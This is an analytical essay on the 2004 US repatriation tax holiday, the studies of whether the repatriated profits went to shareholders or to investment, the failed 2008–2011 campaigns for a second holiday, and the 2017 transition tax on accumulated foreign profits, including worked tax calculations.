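Blouin and Krull compared 357 companies that repatriated profits with 2,339 that did not. Both groups bought back more shares in 2005, but the repatriating companies increased their buybacks by more. The difference was about 0.28 percent of their assets each quarter, or roughly $60 billion over the year, which is about 20 percent of the $291.6 billion they had brought home. Faulkender and Petersen cite the study as finding 50 percent, but its abstract gives about 20 percent.

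The estimate covers only 2005, when many companies had not finished spending the money. The repatriating companies' cash holdings rose from $818 billion to $941 billion that year, and Blouin and Krull suggest that some of the repatriated money may still have been held as cash. They found no significant increase in capital spending, research or acquisitions, although their data on this spending covered the companies' worldwide operations.

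Thomas Brennan, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that the range of 60 to 92 cents was impossibly high. A company that repatriates $10 billion and pays its shareholders $3 billion in total that year cannot have passed on more than 30 cents of each repatriated dollar. Brennan compared repatriations with all payments to shareholders in 2005, whatever the source of the money. He concluded that at most 55 cents per repatriated dollar could have gone to forbidden uses that year, according to an extract in *Brennan Study Upends Conventional Wisdom on Repatriation*, a page from ACT, a business lobby that favoured lower taxes on foreign profits.

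Brennan also estimated how the 20 largest repatriating companies, which brought home 56 percent of the total, used the money from 2005 to 2009. McBride quotes the main results in *Repatriated Foreign Earnings Do Not Mainly Go To Shareholder Payouts*. Of each dollar, 78 cents went to permitted uses, including 54 cents for cash acquisitions and 16 cents for reducing debt, and the other 22 cents went to shareholders. At smaller companies, at least 61 cents of each dollar went to permitted uses.

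Brennan has a good argument against using the 92-cent estimate to describe all the money. That estimate measures repatriations relative to each company's assets, so a medium-sized company counts about as much as Pfizer. It may be accurate for the typical company but not for the typical dollar. The 60-cent estimate is less open to this objection because it is based on dollar amounts. It is still above Brennan's limit, but its margin of error runs from 20 cents to $1.01. That range includes his limit and, barely, Blouin and Krull's 20 percent.

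Brennan's results give much less support to the promise that the holiday would create jobs. Buying another company, like paying down debt, does not directly build a factory or create jobs. Money is also fungible, so a company might have made the same acquisition with other funds. McBride, an economist at the Tax Foundation, welcomes Brennan's findings but says companies chose acquisitions and debt reduction partly because the holiday was temporary and those decisions were easier to reverse than a new factory or higher salaries.

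Dharmapala and colleagues found no significant reduction in debt and no significant growth in property, plant and equipment, which would include assets gained through acquisitions. But those estimates are too imprecise to contradict Brennan. The margin of error for debt is about $2 in either direction for each dollar repatriated.

### Companies that were short of money

Faulkender and Petersen agree that the holiday did not increase investment at the average company, but they argue that the average obscures a minority that needed the cash. They compared each repatriating company's after-tax earnings with its capital spending in each year from 2000 to 2003. Earnings fell short at least once at 44 percent of the companies, which they classed as financially constrained.

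The constrained companies repatriated $78.3 billion, about 27 percent of the money repatriated in the sample. Their investment rose by an estimated $61.5 billion, or 78 percent of what they repatriated. Investment at the other companies did not increase. Across the whole sample, investment rose by about 21 cents per dollar repatriated.

Their definition of investment includes advertising and acquisitions as well as capital spending and research, because the law permitted all of these, so some of the $61.5 billion may have bought existing businesses. They found no significant change in employment, even at the constrained companies.

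Faulkender and Petersen also criticise how earlier studies chose companies for comparison. Some companies had no low-taxed foreign profits to bring home, some had such profits but left them abroad, and others repatriated them. They say that only a comparison between the last two groups shows what repatriation did. The instruments in Dharmapala and colleagues' study mainly separate companies with low-taxed foreign profits from companies without them. If companies with such profits were increasing buybacks for some other reason, that method would wrongly attribute the increase to the holiday.

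Faulkender and Petersen tested this by removing every company that had repatriated. The remaining companies with characteristics that predicted repatriation still increased their payments to shareholders, by nearly the same amount as in the full sample. The holiday could not have directly caused this increase, since none of them had used it. After allowing for this pattern, Faulkender and Petersen estimate that only about 10 cents of each repatriated dollar went to shareholders. Their highest estimate, for buybacks at unconstrained companies, is 25 cents.

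This is the most serious challenge to the estimate of 60 to 92 cents. Dharmapala and colleagues responded to an earlier version of the argument by allowing for a separate time trend at the repatriating companies, and they got similar results. But their test does not explain why companies that stayed out of the holiday also paid more to their shareholders.

Faulkender and Petersen's own comparison has a different weakness, because companies chose whether to repatriate. A cash-poor company with a large project ahead had more reason to use the holiday than one without a project, but it might have found the money elsewhere, at a higher cost, without the holiday. Faulkender and Petersen control for many differences between companies, and they correctly say that the holiday could raise investment only at companies that had an unfunded project. But their data do not show how many of these projects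 would have gone ahead without the holiday.

Faulkender and Petersen also had less complete information on American operations. Dharmapala and colleagues point out that fewer than half of US multinationals reported their American capital spending or employment separately in the published data for 2005. When they applied one of Faulkender and Petersen's measures of constraint to the government data, they estimated that American capital spending rose by only 5 cents per dollar. That estimate has a range of minus 55 to 65 cents and excludes acquisitions and research, so it does not settle the disagreement.

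Companies that were not short of cash brought home nearly three quarters of the money, and neither study finds that they invested more as a result. The holiday may have helped some companies that were short of cash, but Congress offered the same low rate to all companies.

### Whether payments to shareholders helped anyway

Supporters of lower repatriation taxes also argued that buybacks were good for the economy. ACT cites a 2011 study by the economist Laura Tyson and two colleagues to argue that shareholders reinvest the money in other companies or spend it. Blouin and Krull found that repatriating companies had more spare cash than others and that their growth prospects had been getting worse. Paying the money out may have been these companies' most efficient option, because shareholders could move it to businesses with better uses for it.

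This argument is reasonable, but none of these studies measured how much of the money led to new investment. A shareholder who sells shares back to the company and buys another company's existing shares passes the cash to a different investor. The cash pays for a new project only if someone along the way lends it to a growing business or buys newly issued shares.

Much of the offshore cash was probably already in American bank accounts and bonds, so paying it to shareholders may have added little to the money available for new projects.

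## How the first holiday raised hopes of a second, and why Congress refused it

The House and Senate negotiators who wrote the final version of the 2004 Act declared that they had "no intent" to extend the holiday or enact it again. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the concern was that companies would otherwise stockpile profits abroad and wait for another holiday.

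Companies had good reason to doubt this promise, which appeared in a report accompanying the law and could not bind a later Congress. The 2004 Act also left deferral in place, so companies would soon have the same reason to lobby again. In 2007 David Rosenbloom, who directed the international tax programme at New York University's law school, suggested that Congress could swear "on two stacks of Bibles" never to grant another holiday and still not be believed, because it had already granted one (quoted in Citizens for Tax Justice, 2009).

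Shaviro was among the tax experts who expected a second holiday, partly because of how Congress counts costs. Official revenue estimates cover about ten years, and a holiday raises money almost immediately, while much of its cost comes later, some of it after those ten years. The first holiday had also raised more early revenue than expected, because companies paid $312 billion in qualifying dividends, not the $235 billion the Joint Committee on Taxation had forecast.

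### Faster accumulation after 2005

Thomas Brennan, the law professor who disputed the highest estimates of payouts to shareholders, also studied what companies did after the holiday. *What Happens After a Holiday?* (Brennan 2010) used the public filings of large multinationals that had brought home 79 percent of the repatriated money. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Tax Holiday for Overseas Corporate Profits Would Increase Deficits*, these companies added on average three times as much to their permanently reinvested earnings in each of the three years after the holiday as in each of the ten years before it. The additions soon exceeded the amount the companies had repatriated.

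Brennan found that the increase came from companies declaring a larger share of their foreign profits permanently reinvested, and from some kinds of company earning more abroad relative to their earnings at home. He suggests that the holiday had conditioned companies to expect another one. If so, the holiday may have left more money abroad in the long run, even though it brought money home in 2005. Brennan cautions that his results show a correlation and do not prove the cause.

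The tripling overstates the change in behaviour, because foreign profits were already growing before the holiday. If yearly additions had kept growing by 10 percent a year, the average for the next three years would have been about 1.8 times the average for the previous ten.

The Senate subcommittee published figures for the companies that had repatriated the most. The table covers five of the top ten and omits those with missing figures, large mergers or a sharp fall in 2004 as they prepared to use the holiday.

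| Company | Added to undistributed foreign earnings, 2000 to 2004 | Added, 2006 to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson | $9.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Hewlett-Packard | $3.5 billion | $18.8 billion |
| IBM | $4.2 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Bristol-Myers Squibb | $10.9 billion | $5.1 billion |
| DuPont | $5.0 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Total | $32.7 billion | $70.6 billion |

The total more than doubled, but two of the five companies added less than before. The subcommittee gave the example of Merck, whose foreign earnings doubled from $20.1 billion in 2004 to $40.4 billion in 2010. Part of that increase came from Merck's merger with Schering-Plough, which had $7.5 billion of such earnings in 2008.

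The subcommittee also cites a Congressional Research Service finding that unrepatriated earnings had grown since the holiday by 81 percent at the companies that used it and by 72 percent at all companies. The difference is small, especially since the companies that used the holiday started from balances they had just reduced. Companies that skipped the first holiday might have been waiting for a second, but the similar growth rates also suggest that something besides the holiday was increasing profits abroad.

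### Companies that expected another holiday

*Repatriation Taxes and Foreign Cash Holdings* (De Simone, Piotroski and Tomy, 2019) tested more directly whether companies were waiting for a second holiday. It used the characteristics of companies that had repatriated money under the first holiday to estimate how likely each multinational was to use another. According to Shaviro's account of the study, the likely users were larger and more profitable than other multinationals. They had more cash, less debt and more deferred tax on foreign profits, but their profits had been growing more slowly.

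De Simone and colleagues compared likely and unlikely users before and after Congress began to discuss a repeat. They date the change in expectations to the REAP Act of 2008, a bill that proposed a second holiday on much the same terms as the first. By the end of 2011, members of Congress had introduced six more bills that raised the prospect of one.

The 594 companies most likely to use a repatriation tax holiday accumulated between $376 billion and $488 billion of excess cash from 2008 to 2011, the Chicago Booth Review reports. This was cash beyond what similar companies would normally hold, and it averaged between $630 million and $820 million per company.

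Likely users differed from the other companies in several further ways while a holiday seemed possible:

- Their share prices rose more around the introduction of the REAP Act.
- They cut back more on share buybacks, though not on dividends.
- They shifted more profits to low-tax countries and declared more of their earnings permanently reinvested.
- They lobbied more for a holiday. Those that did not lobby built up extra cash too, as free riders would.

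Most of these differences disappeared after 2011, when a second holiday had become less likely.

The hopes for a second holiday coincided with the financial crisis, which complicates this study's findings. Many companies saved cash in those years as a precaution, and those likely to use a holiday may have reacted to the crisis differently from the others. The end of the crisis could also explain why the differences faded. But a company afraid of running short of money would normally keep its cash where it could spend it. The increase in profit shifting therefore fits hope of a holiday better than fear of the crisis.

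Company accounts rarely showed how much cash was abroad, so De Simone and colleagues measured total cash. They argued that the growth was in foreign cash, based on the foreign cash that some companies disclosed voluntarily and on comparisons with purely domestic companies and with foreign companies.

Shaviro finds the results persuasive but questions one explanation for them. The REAP Act copied the 2004 Act's cap, which was the larger of $500 million and a company's permanently reinvested earnings. De Simone and colleagues suggest that companies declared more earnings permanently reinvested to raise their cap. Shaviro doubts that many expected to need more than $500 million. He suggests that the prospect of a holiday made companies more willing to make the declaration, since they could later reverse it and record only a small tax expense. On either explanation, the companies most likely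 to repatriate their profits were increasingly telling their auditors that they would keep them abroad.

### Other causes of the build-up

Profits would have accumulated abroad even if nobody had expected a second holiday. In an April 2011 letter that the Senate subcommittee reprinted, the Joint Committee described several causes that began earlier. American companies had been selling more abroad for decades and were increasingly placing their most profitable investments there. Treasury rules from the 1990s and exceptions that Congress added to subpart F had also made deferral easier.

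The effect of the 2006 exception for payments between foreign subsidiaries is especially hard to separate from that of the holiday, because companies could use the exception to move profits into tax havens just as Brennan's post-holiday period began. Foreign governments were also cutting their tax rates.

These objections apply less to the study by De Simone and colleagues than to Brennan's, because most of the changes affected likely and unlikely users of a holiday alike. Its estimate of $376 billion to $488 billion in excess cash would be roughly a quarter of the growth in undistributed foreign earnings between 2002 and 2012, which was about $1.7 trillion, even if all the excess cash was abroad. The periods do not match and the estimate covers only cash, but the comparison suggests that hope of a second holiday was a substantial cause of the build-up, though probably not the main one.

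### The attempts of 2008 and 2009

Companies asked for a second holiday less than four years after the first became law. While Congress was preparing a stimulus package of about $150 billion, a group of companies and trade associations urged it to include a holiday, in a letter that Tax Notes published. They said the holiday would put at least twice as much money into the economy as the package. In January 2008 Senator John Ensign, a Nevada Republican, proposed a holiday at a 5 percent rate, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2008).

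A year later, Ensign and Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, tried to add a tax holiday with a 5.25 percent rate to a stimulus bill of about $900 billion. Boxer said that companies held some $800 billion abroad and that the amendment set stricter rules than the 2004 Act on how they could spend the money, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Senate Rejects Cutting Company Repatriation Tax Rate* (2009).

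Allen Sinai, who had made the jobs forecast for the first holiday, gave supporters another in November 2008, predicting that a second holiday would add up to 614,000 jobs by 2011. He used a computer simulation of an economy in which companies were short of credit, but no detailed evidence on what companies had done with the repatriated money in 2005. By 2011 Sinai himself said the case for a holiday had weakened because companies had so much cash.

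The amendment broke a Senate budget rule, so its sponsors needed 60 votes to waive it. On February 3, 2009, they lost 42 to 55, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 111th Congress* (2009). The subcommittee's report incorrectly gives the count as 52 to 44. The 42 supporters were 33 Republicans, eight Democrats and the independent Joseph Lieberman. Max Baucus, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's tax-writing committee, argued that the first holiday had not worked. Boxer replied that there was "evidence to the contrary", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Boxer's push for multinational tax break goes against party*.

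Seven Republicans also voted no, including Charles Grassley, who had praised the first holiday in 2004 for bringing foreign earnings home. The Democrats who voted no included Charles Schumer of New York and Kay Hagan of North Carolina, who both promoted a holiday two years later.

### The WIN America campaign

In 2011 the supporters organised a larger campaign through a coalition called WIN America. Its members included Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Pfizer, Qualcomm, Duke Energy and Kodak. Several of them had used the first holiday. By October, members of Congress had offered several versions:

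| Proposal in 2011 | Tax rate | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin Brady's House bill | 5.25% | Similar to the 2004 Act |
| Brian Bilbray's House bill | 0% | Companies must have a plan to reinvest the money in the United States, or pay 5.25% |
| Senate bill from Kay Hagan and John McCain | 8.75%, falling to 5.25% | Lower rate for companies that add workers, with penalties for layoffs |
| Plan from senators Charles Schumer and Mark Kirk | Not settled | The tax receipts would fund an infrastructure bank |

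Hagan and McCain were responding to the layoffs after the first holiday. Outsiders can check the size of a payroll more easily than they can trace particular dollars, but the lower rate would also have rewarded companies that were going to hire anyway.

Treasury & Risk reported that WIN America itself spent $760,000 in a little over a year, but this was only a small part of the campaign. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, found that 58 companies and organisations had listed repatriation among their lobbying subjects in the first nine months of 2011. They spent at least $71.2 million on lobbying on all subjects. If a tenth of that concerned the holiday, they spent about $7 million on it. The coalition and its members had more than 160 lobbyists, including Jim McCrery, a former Republican congressman, and a former legislative director for Dave Camp, who chaired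 the House Ways and Means Committee.

The companies lobbying for a second holiday also paid for a report on the benefits of one, according to Kiplinger's *Laura Tyson Pushes a Corporate Tax Break*. The economist Laura Tyson wrote the report with two colleagues, and the New America Foundation, a think tank with many Democratic allies, published it in October 2011. New America had put its name on the cover without writing or reviewing it, and the foundation's president, Steve Coll, said he wished he had known more about the funding. Tyson had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and was a director of Kodak, which had brought home $580 million under the first holiday. She said she had not known that Kodak was paying for the campaign and that her position at the company was irrelevant if the estimates were accurate.

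Tyson and her colleagues accepted in their report that 74 percent of the money would go to shareholders, which was more candid than the forecasts of 2003. They argued that shareholders would spend 25 to 40 cents of each dollar, and that this spending, together with the companies' own hiring and investment, could create between 1.3 million and 2.5 million jobs. But shareholders already owned the companies that held the money, and may already have counted it as part of their wealth. If so, a buyback would give them cash in exchange for shares of similar value, and they would have no obvious reason to spend so much of it.

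Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, made a similar argument about shareholders in a paper for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby.

### How a tax cut could raise money and then lose it

WIN America said on its website that a holiday would help reduce the deficit at no cost to taxpayers. The Joint Committee estimated that a holiday would cost $78.7 billion over a decade, and explained the figure in its April 2011 letter to Lloyd Doggett, a Texas Democrat who opposed the idea.

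A holiday raises revenue when a company brings home money that it would otherwise have left abroad for the whole decade. In the Joint Committee's example, a company pays $4 on a $100 dividend, slightly less than the 5.25 percent rate because of foreign tax credits. Without the holiday, the government would have received nothing from this $100 during the decade.

A repatriation holiday loses revenue on dividends that companies would have paid anyway. Suppose a company would have repatriated $100 in 2013 and paid $25 in tax. If there were a holiday in 2011, the company would bring the money home early and pay $4, and the government would lose $21. To make up that loss, the government would have to collect the holiday tax on $525 of dividends that would otherwise have stayed abroad.

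The Joint Committee expected companies to repatriate about $700 billion, including $200 billion that they would have repatriated during the decade anyway. That meant only $250 of additional dividends for every $100 that companies would have paid anyway, less than half of what the government needed to break even.

The third effect is that, after two holidays in seven years, companies would probably treat them as a regular part of the tax system. They would then have more reason to invest and book profits abroad, and to keep the profits there until the next holiday. The government would collect less tax on profits earned in the United States as well as on repatriated ones.

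The letter does not break down the cost by effect, but applying the example's tax rates to all the money gives a rough division. The same method works for a second proposal, which would have let companies deduct 70 percent of their dividends instead of 85 percent, doubling the tax in the example to $8.

| Ten-year effect on tax revenue | 85% deduction | 70% deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Money repatriated | $700 billion | $325 billion |
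| Amount that would have come home anyway | $200 billion | $125 billion |
| Tax collected during the holiday | +$28 billion | +$26 billion |
| Ordinary tax lost on money that would have come anyway | −$50 billion | −$31 billion |
| Remainder, mostly from more profits placed abroad | −$57 billion | −$36 billion |
| Official estimate | −$78.7 billion | −$41.7 billion |

The first five rows for each proposal are consistent with the official yearly figures. In those figures, the 85 percent version would have raised $25.5 billion in its first three fiscal years, then lost about $12 billion to $14 billion a year until 2021. The 70 percent version would have raised nearly as much early revenue at about half the total cost, because fewer companies would have used it and those that did would have paid more.

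These figures also show why Schumer's plan to pay for an infrastructure bank with the tax receipts was weak. The government could have spent the first $25 billion on the bank, but it would then have had to find about $104 billion to cover the losses over the next eight years.

### Why the estimate rose from $3.3 billion to $78.7 billion

The 2011 estimate of a second holiday's cost was about 24 times the 2004 estimate for the first. Expected repatriations had only tripled, from $235 billion to $700 billion, so the growth in offshore profits explains just part of the difference.

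The two estimates also differ in how the losses change over time. In 2004 the Joint Committee expected the holiday to lose $2.1 billion in its second year and only $0.1 billion in its tenth. That decline would be expected if the main cost was the ordinary tax companies would have paid later on dividends they brought forward. In 2011 the committee expected a loss of nearly $12 billion even in the final year, which fits a lasting change in where companies put their profits. The committee had also allowed in 2004 for some companies to anticipate a second holiday, but a second holiday would give companies much more reason to expect a third.

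Most of the increase came after early 2009, when the Joint Committee estimated that a similar proposal would cost $28.6 billion. The committee gave three reasons for the change. Permanently reinvested earnings had grown, rising at 75 of the largest companies from about $250 billion in 2005 to more than $700 billion in 2010. The economy was recovering from the recession, so forecasts of corporate profits were higher. Some companies had also shown they would bring money home at the ordinary tax rate if they needed it badly enough.

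Supporters' main objection to the estimate was that the money would otherwise stay abroad, so the government could not lose tax on it. But when the drug maker Pfizer bought Wyeth in 2009, the two companies gave up the permanently reinvested status of about $34 billion in offshore profits to help pay for the deal. At the tax rate Wyeth had disclosed for its share, the tax on the full amount would have been about $6.8 billion. American companies also repatriated between $50 billion and $100 billion in an ordinary year. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that $200 billion of the holiday money would have come home anyway over ten years.

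The third effect is much less certain, because nobody could observe how a second holiday would change companies' expectations. A critic could reasonably reject that part of the estimate, but the holiday would still have lost about $22 billion without it, by the rough division above.

### Why the second campaign failed

In October 2011 the campaign for a second holiday looked strong. Eric Cantor, the second-ranking House Republican, supported a holiday, and so did Schumer, the third-ranking Senate Democrat. The Center for Public Integrity counted 73 members of Congress as co-sponsors. An opponent at Citizens for Tax Justice later said the effort had seemed "unstoppable".

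A second holiday lacked support from the people who controlled tax legislation. Newmyer (2011), in *Tax repatriation talks heat up but key support is missing*, noted that Harry Reid and John Boehner, the leaders of the Senate and the House, had said little about it. None of the ten senators behind the Hagan–McCain bill sat on the tax-writing committee, and the Obama administration was hostile to the idea.

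Opposition came from allies of both parties. Labour unions thought a holiday would encourage companies to move jobs abroad, and small-business groups objected that their members would get nothing. The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, concluded on October 3 that a second holiday would have a "minuscule effect" on investment and jobs. Levin's subcommittee published its critical report eight days later. Grover Norquist, a prominent conservative anti-tax campaigner, defended share buybacks but conceded that Heritage was probably right about investment.

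Large companies were divided as well. *Corporate Leaders Reject Repatriation Tax Proposal* (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, 2011) reports that the finance chiefs of Caterpillar, Kimberly-Clark, United Technologies and Zimmer, a maker of medical devices, told a House hearing in May 2011 that a one-time holiday would be a mistake. They wanted broader corporate tax reform instead. IBM, which had brought home $9.5 billion under the first holiday, called a second one a distraction from that goal. The multinationals had mostly wanted the same thing in 2004, but by 2011 some thought a holiday might prevent a permanent change to the tax system.

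The published evidence on the first holiday made it harder to promise that a second would create jobs, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Much of it was available by 2010, and Schumer and Hagan still moved from opposing a holiday to promoting one. The revenue estimate mattered more directly, because Congress would have had to offset the cost or add to a deficit that many members were trying to reduce. Shapiro and Mathur (2015), who supported a later proposal from Boxer and the Republican senator Rand Paul, also blamed the Joint Committee's forecasts for delaying such bills.

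Yet the Joint Committee had predicted a loss in 2004 too, and Congress passed that holiday anyway. The predicted loss was much smaller then, and the holiday was part of a bill that Congress needed to pass to end European tariffs. The 2011 campaign had no comparable bill until December, when Brady and others tried to add a holiday to an extension of a payroll tax cut, but House Republican leaders left it out.

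Those leaders wanted to use the offshore profits to help pay for tax reform. Camp's draft, which he had published in late October, would end most US tax on future foreign profits and charge companies 5.25 percent on the profits they already held abroad. A lobbyist who worked on the WIN America campaign said the holiday met resistance partly because Congress had come to see the offshore money as a way to finance reform. A holiday would have used up some of that money and satisfied many of the companies pressing for a permanent change.

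This was probably the decisive reason, because Republicans controlled the House and had provided most of the votes for a holiday in 2009. The coalition dropped two of its three lobbying firms in March 2012 and suspended its campaign. Camp's draft had offered coalition members the 5.25 percent rate they were lobbying for, but they would have had to pay it whether or not they brought the money home.

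## How the 2017 law taxed the accumulated profits

In December 2017 Congress taxed the profits that American companies had built up abroad since 1986, at 15.5 percent on the part they held as cash and 8 percent on the rest. Companies owed the tax even if they left the money abroad. Dave Camp's 2011 draft would have taxed the profits the same way, but at only 5.25 percent.

### From an academic proposal to both parties' plans

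Other countries did not tax old profits when they stopped taxing foreign dividends, according to Shaviro. He believes he was the first person in the United States to call for such a tax, in a 2010 paper. He credits the underlying idea to David Bradford and William Andrews, who developed it for a reform of how the United States taxed domestic companies and their shareholders.

Companies cannot avoid a tax on old profits by earning less, because they have already earned the money. Exempting those profits would also have given companies a windfall for past decisions, the objection Brumbaugh had raised to the first holiday.

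By 2015 both parties had plans for a compulsory tax on the accumulated profits. According to the House Committee on Ways and Means' record of the June 2015 hearing, Barthold compared two of these plans with a voluntary holiday. The table also includes a bill from John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat.

| Plan | Rate on cash | Rate on other profits | Could companies decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp's tax reform bill, 2014 | 8.75% | 3.5% | No |
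| Delaney's bill, December 2014 | 8.75% | 8.75% | No |
| President Obama's budget for 2016 | 14% | 14% | No |
| Bill from Rand Paul and Barbara Boxer, 2015 | 6.5% | 6.5% | Yes |

Camp reached his two rates by proposing that companies deduct 75 percent of their cash profits and 90 percent of their other profits, then pay the 35 percent tax on the rest. He would have exempted 95 percent of later foreign dividends from tax. Obama proposed a 19 percent minimum tax on later foreign profits, with no further tax when companies brought them home.

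Delaney's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Infrastructure and Global Tax Competitiveness Act of 2014* (2014), is close to the 2017 Act in much of its wording and has the same eight-instalment schedule. It gave Congress 18 months to reform international taxation and included a fallback reform in case Congress missed the deadline.

House Republicans kept Camp's rates of 8.75 and 3.5 percent in their 2016 tax reform plan. The rates then rose with almost every draft of the 2017 bill. The first House version, published on November 2, set them at 12 and 5 percent. The House passed 14 and 7 percent, the Senate passed about 14.5 and 7.5 percent, and negotiators from the two chambers settled on 15.5 and 8 percent. The higher rates helped pay for the bill's other tax cuts, including the largest one for companies, a reduction in the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent.

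### The plans to spend the money on roads

All four plans in the table directed money to roads or other infrastructure. The Highway Trust Fund, which pays for federal road spending, depended on fuel taxes that no longer covered its costs. Camp's plan would have given it about $125 billion. Delaney wanted to create an infrastructure fund and give the highway fund what was left. A later bill had the same design (U.S. House of Representatives, 2015).

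The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Fix the Debt Paper on Camp's Tax Reform Proposal* objects that Camp's bill used the $125 billion twice, counting it towards the cost of the tax cuts, which made the bill look deficit-neutral, and also promising it to the highway fund. The committee, which campaigns for lower deficits, also objects that Camp was using temporary revenue to pay for permanent rate cuts. The second objection applies to the 2017 Act too, because thirty years of accumulated profits can be taxed only once.

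At the 2015 hearing, Richard Neal defended the older principle that drivers should pay for roads through the fuel tax. David Reichert, the chairman, expected witnesses to say that a compulsory charge outside a wider reform would be a tax increase on American companies. Curtis Dubay of the Heritage Foundation opposed a holiday or a deemed repatriation just to fund roads, but accepted a deemed repatriation as part of a shift to exempting foreign profits.

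Congress took the second course in 2017. It reserved none of the money for roads.

### How the charge differed from a holiday

Congress wrote the new tax into section 965 of the tax code, which had contained the 2004 holiday, as a bar association pointed out in comments published in Tax Notes. The new tax was compulsory, unlike the holiday, which 843 companies had chosen to use. About 6,700 corporations reported profits under the new tax.

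Companies could pay the tax from any source. Congress set no conditions on how companies spent the money, so they did not need reinvestment plans like those required in 2004.

The 2017 law differed most from the 2004 holiday in what companies could expect afterwards. The 2004 holiday had left them hoping for another. After 2017, a company had already incurred the tax on its old profits, and corporate parents could deduct 100 percent of most later dividends from their foreign subsidiaries, so delaying such a dividend no longer saved any US tax on it. In Shaviro's view, the main advantage of a zero rate is that companies can believe it will last.

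Until Congress passed the law, however, the prospect of a deemed repatriation gave companies the same reason to wait as a possible holiday did. In 2015 a company with $100 of cash from profits that no government had taxed would owe $35 if it brought the money home immediately, but $8.75 if it left the money abroad and Congress enacted Camp's plan. Six years of low-rate proposals had probably added to the profits that the tax eventually covered.

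### How companies calculated the tax

The tax applied to American shareholders, including individuals, who owned at least 10 percent of a foreign corporation. The corporation also had to be American-controlled or have an American company that owned at least 10 percent of it. Thomson Reuters' *Prop regs on Sec. 965 deemed repatriation/transition tax* sets out the calculation.

A company first measured the profits each subsidiary had accumulated since 1986, excluding any the United States had already taxed. It measured them as of November 2 and December 31, 2017, and used the larger amount. House Republicans published their bill on November 2, so a company could not shrink its tax by reducing a subsidiary's profits in the last weeks of the year. Paying a dividend to the parent during the year did not reduce the amount either. But a company could subtract the accumulated losses of some subsidiaries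 from the profits of others.

The company then added up its subsidiaries' cash. Congress defined cash to include government bonds, commercial paper, foreign currency, traded shares and the money customers owed each subsidiary, less what it owed its suppliers. A company whose tax year matched the calendar year used either its cash at the end of 2017 or the average of its 2015 and 2016 year-end figures, whichever was larger. If its subsidiaries had held $60 billion on both earlier dates and then spent $50 billion on a foreign acquisition in 2017, it still had to count $60 billion. The IRS could also disregard any transaction whose main purposes included reducing the cash figure.

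Suppose a company has $100 billion of accumulated profits abroad, $60 billion of it matched by cash. Its tax before credits is:

$60 billion × 15.5% + $40 billion × 8% = $9.3 billion + $3.2 billion = $12.5 billion

The law reached these rates through deductions, as Camp's plan had. At the ordinary 35 percent rate, a company pays 15.5 percent if it deducts 55.7 percent of the profit, and 8 percent if it deducts 77.1 percent. The company in the example deducts about $64.3 billion and pays 35 percent on the remaining $35.7 billion, for the same $12.5 billion in tax.

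Congress reduced the foreign tax credit by the same percentages. Suppose the company's subsidiaries had paid $10 billion of foreign tax, in addition to the $100 billion they kept. The parent loses 64.3 percent of the credit and keeps about $3.6 billion. It must also add that $3.6 billion to its taxable income, because a company that claims the credit ordinarily owes US tax on its profits before foreign tax. Its US tax falls from $12.5 billion to about $10.2 billion.

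The company could pay in eight yearly instalments without interest. On a bill of $12.5 billion, the schedule was:

| Instalment | Share of the tax | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First to fifth, each | 8% | $1 billion |
| Sixth | 15% | $1.875 billion |
| Seventh | 20% | $2.5 billion |
| Eighth | 25% | $3.125 billion |

Sixty percent of the tax was due in the last three years. If the company could earn 4 percent a year in the meantime, it needed only about $10.5 billion at the start to make all eight payments, so the delay was worth about 16 percent of the tax. The delay also gave companies that had invested their profits in factories time to raise the money elsewhere.

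### Compared with the old repatriation tax

Congress cut the credit in proportion to the deduction, so the 2017 Act reduced the old tax by the same percentage at every level of foreign tax. The tax fell by about 56 percent on profits held as cash and 77 percent on other profits. The table applies these reductions to $100 of profit before foreign tax, leaving out instalments and any credits from other subsidiaries.

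| Foreign tax already paid | Old repatriation tax | 2004 holiday | 2017 Act, cash | 2017 Act, other profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $35.00 | $5.25 | $15.50 | $8.00 |
| $20 | $15.00 | $2.25 | $6.64 | $3.43 |
| $35 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Companies paid far less than they would have owed on a dividend under the old law, but more than they had paid under the holiday. Those that had shifted the most profit to tax havens owed the most, and they also received the largest tax reductions in dollar terms.

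### What companies asked for

Public records only partly show what companies wanted from the tax before Congress passed it. Lobbying disclosures list bills and topics, but generally not the rate a company asked for. Positions from earlier campaigns are better documented. WIN America wanted a voluntary 5.25 percent rate, while the finance chiefs who testified in 2011 wanted permanent reform of the corporate tax.

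The record of the 2015 hearing lists written submissions from nine groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Chemistry Council and the RATE Coalition, which represented companies seeking a lower corporate tax rate. Road builders, makers of traffic safety equipment and a cycling organisation also wrote in.

Roosevelt Institute (2023), a report from a progressive think tank, found that almost 400 multinationals' own estimates of the tax totaled $271 billion, including $37 billion for Apple. If all of Apple's profits had counted as cash, each percentage point on the rate would have cost it roughly $2.4 billion. Apple and similar companies therefore had a strong reason to resist the increases between drafts, though these figures do not show how hard they resisted or whether they slowed the increases.

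After the law passed, companies and their advisers turned to the Treasury Department and the IRS, which had to write the detailed rules. Moving profits from the cash category to the other one saved 7.5 cents on the dollar, or $75 million for every $1 billion. The IRS's *Regulations Regarding the Transition Tax Under Section 965 and Related Provisions* (2019) describes what commenters asked for, without naming them. They wanted the IRS to stop counting as cash:

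- money that local regulators would not let a subsidiary move;
- money set aside for a foreign acquisition under a contract signed before November 2, 2017;
- traded shares that gave the subsidiary control of another company;
- raw materials and goods in stock that also trade on commodity markets.

Others asked to subtract more debts, including wages and licence fees, from the money customers owed. One commenter asked the government to grant no further exceptions.

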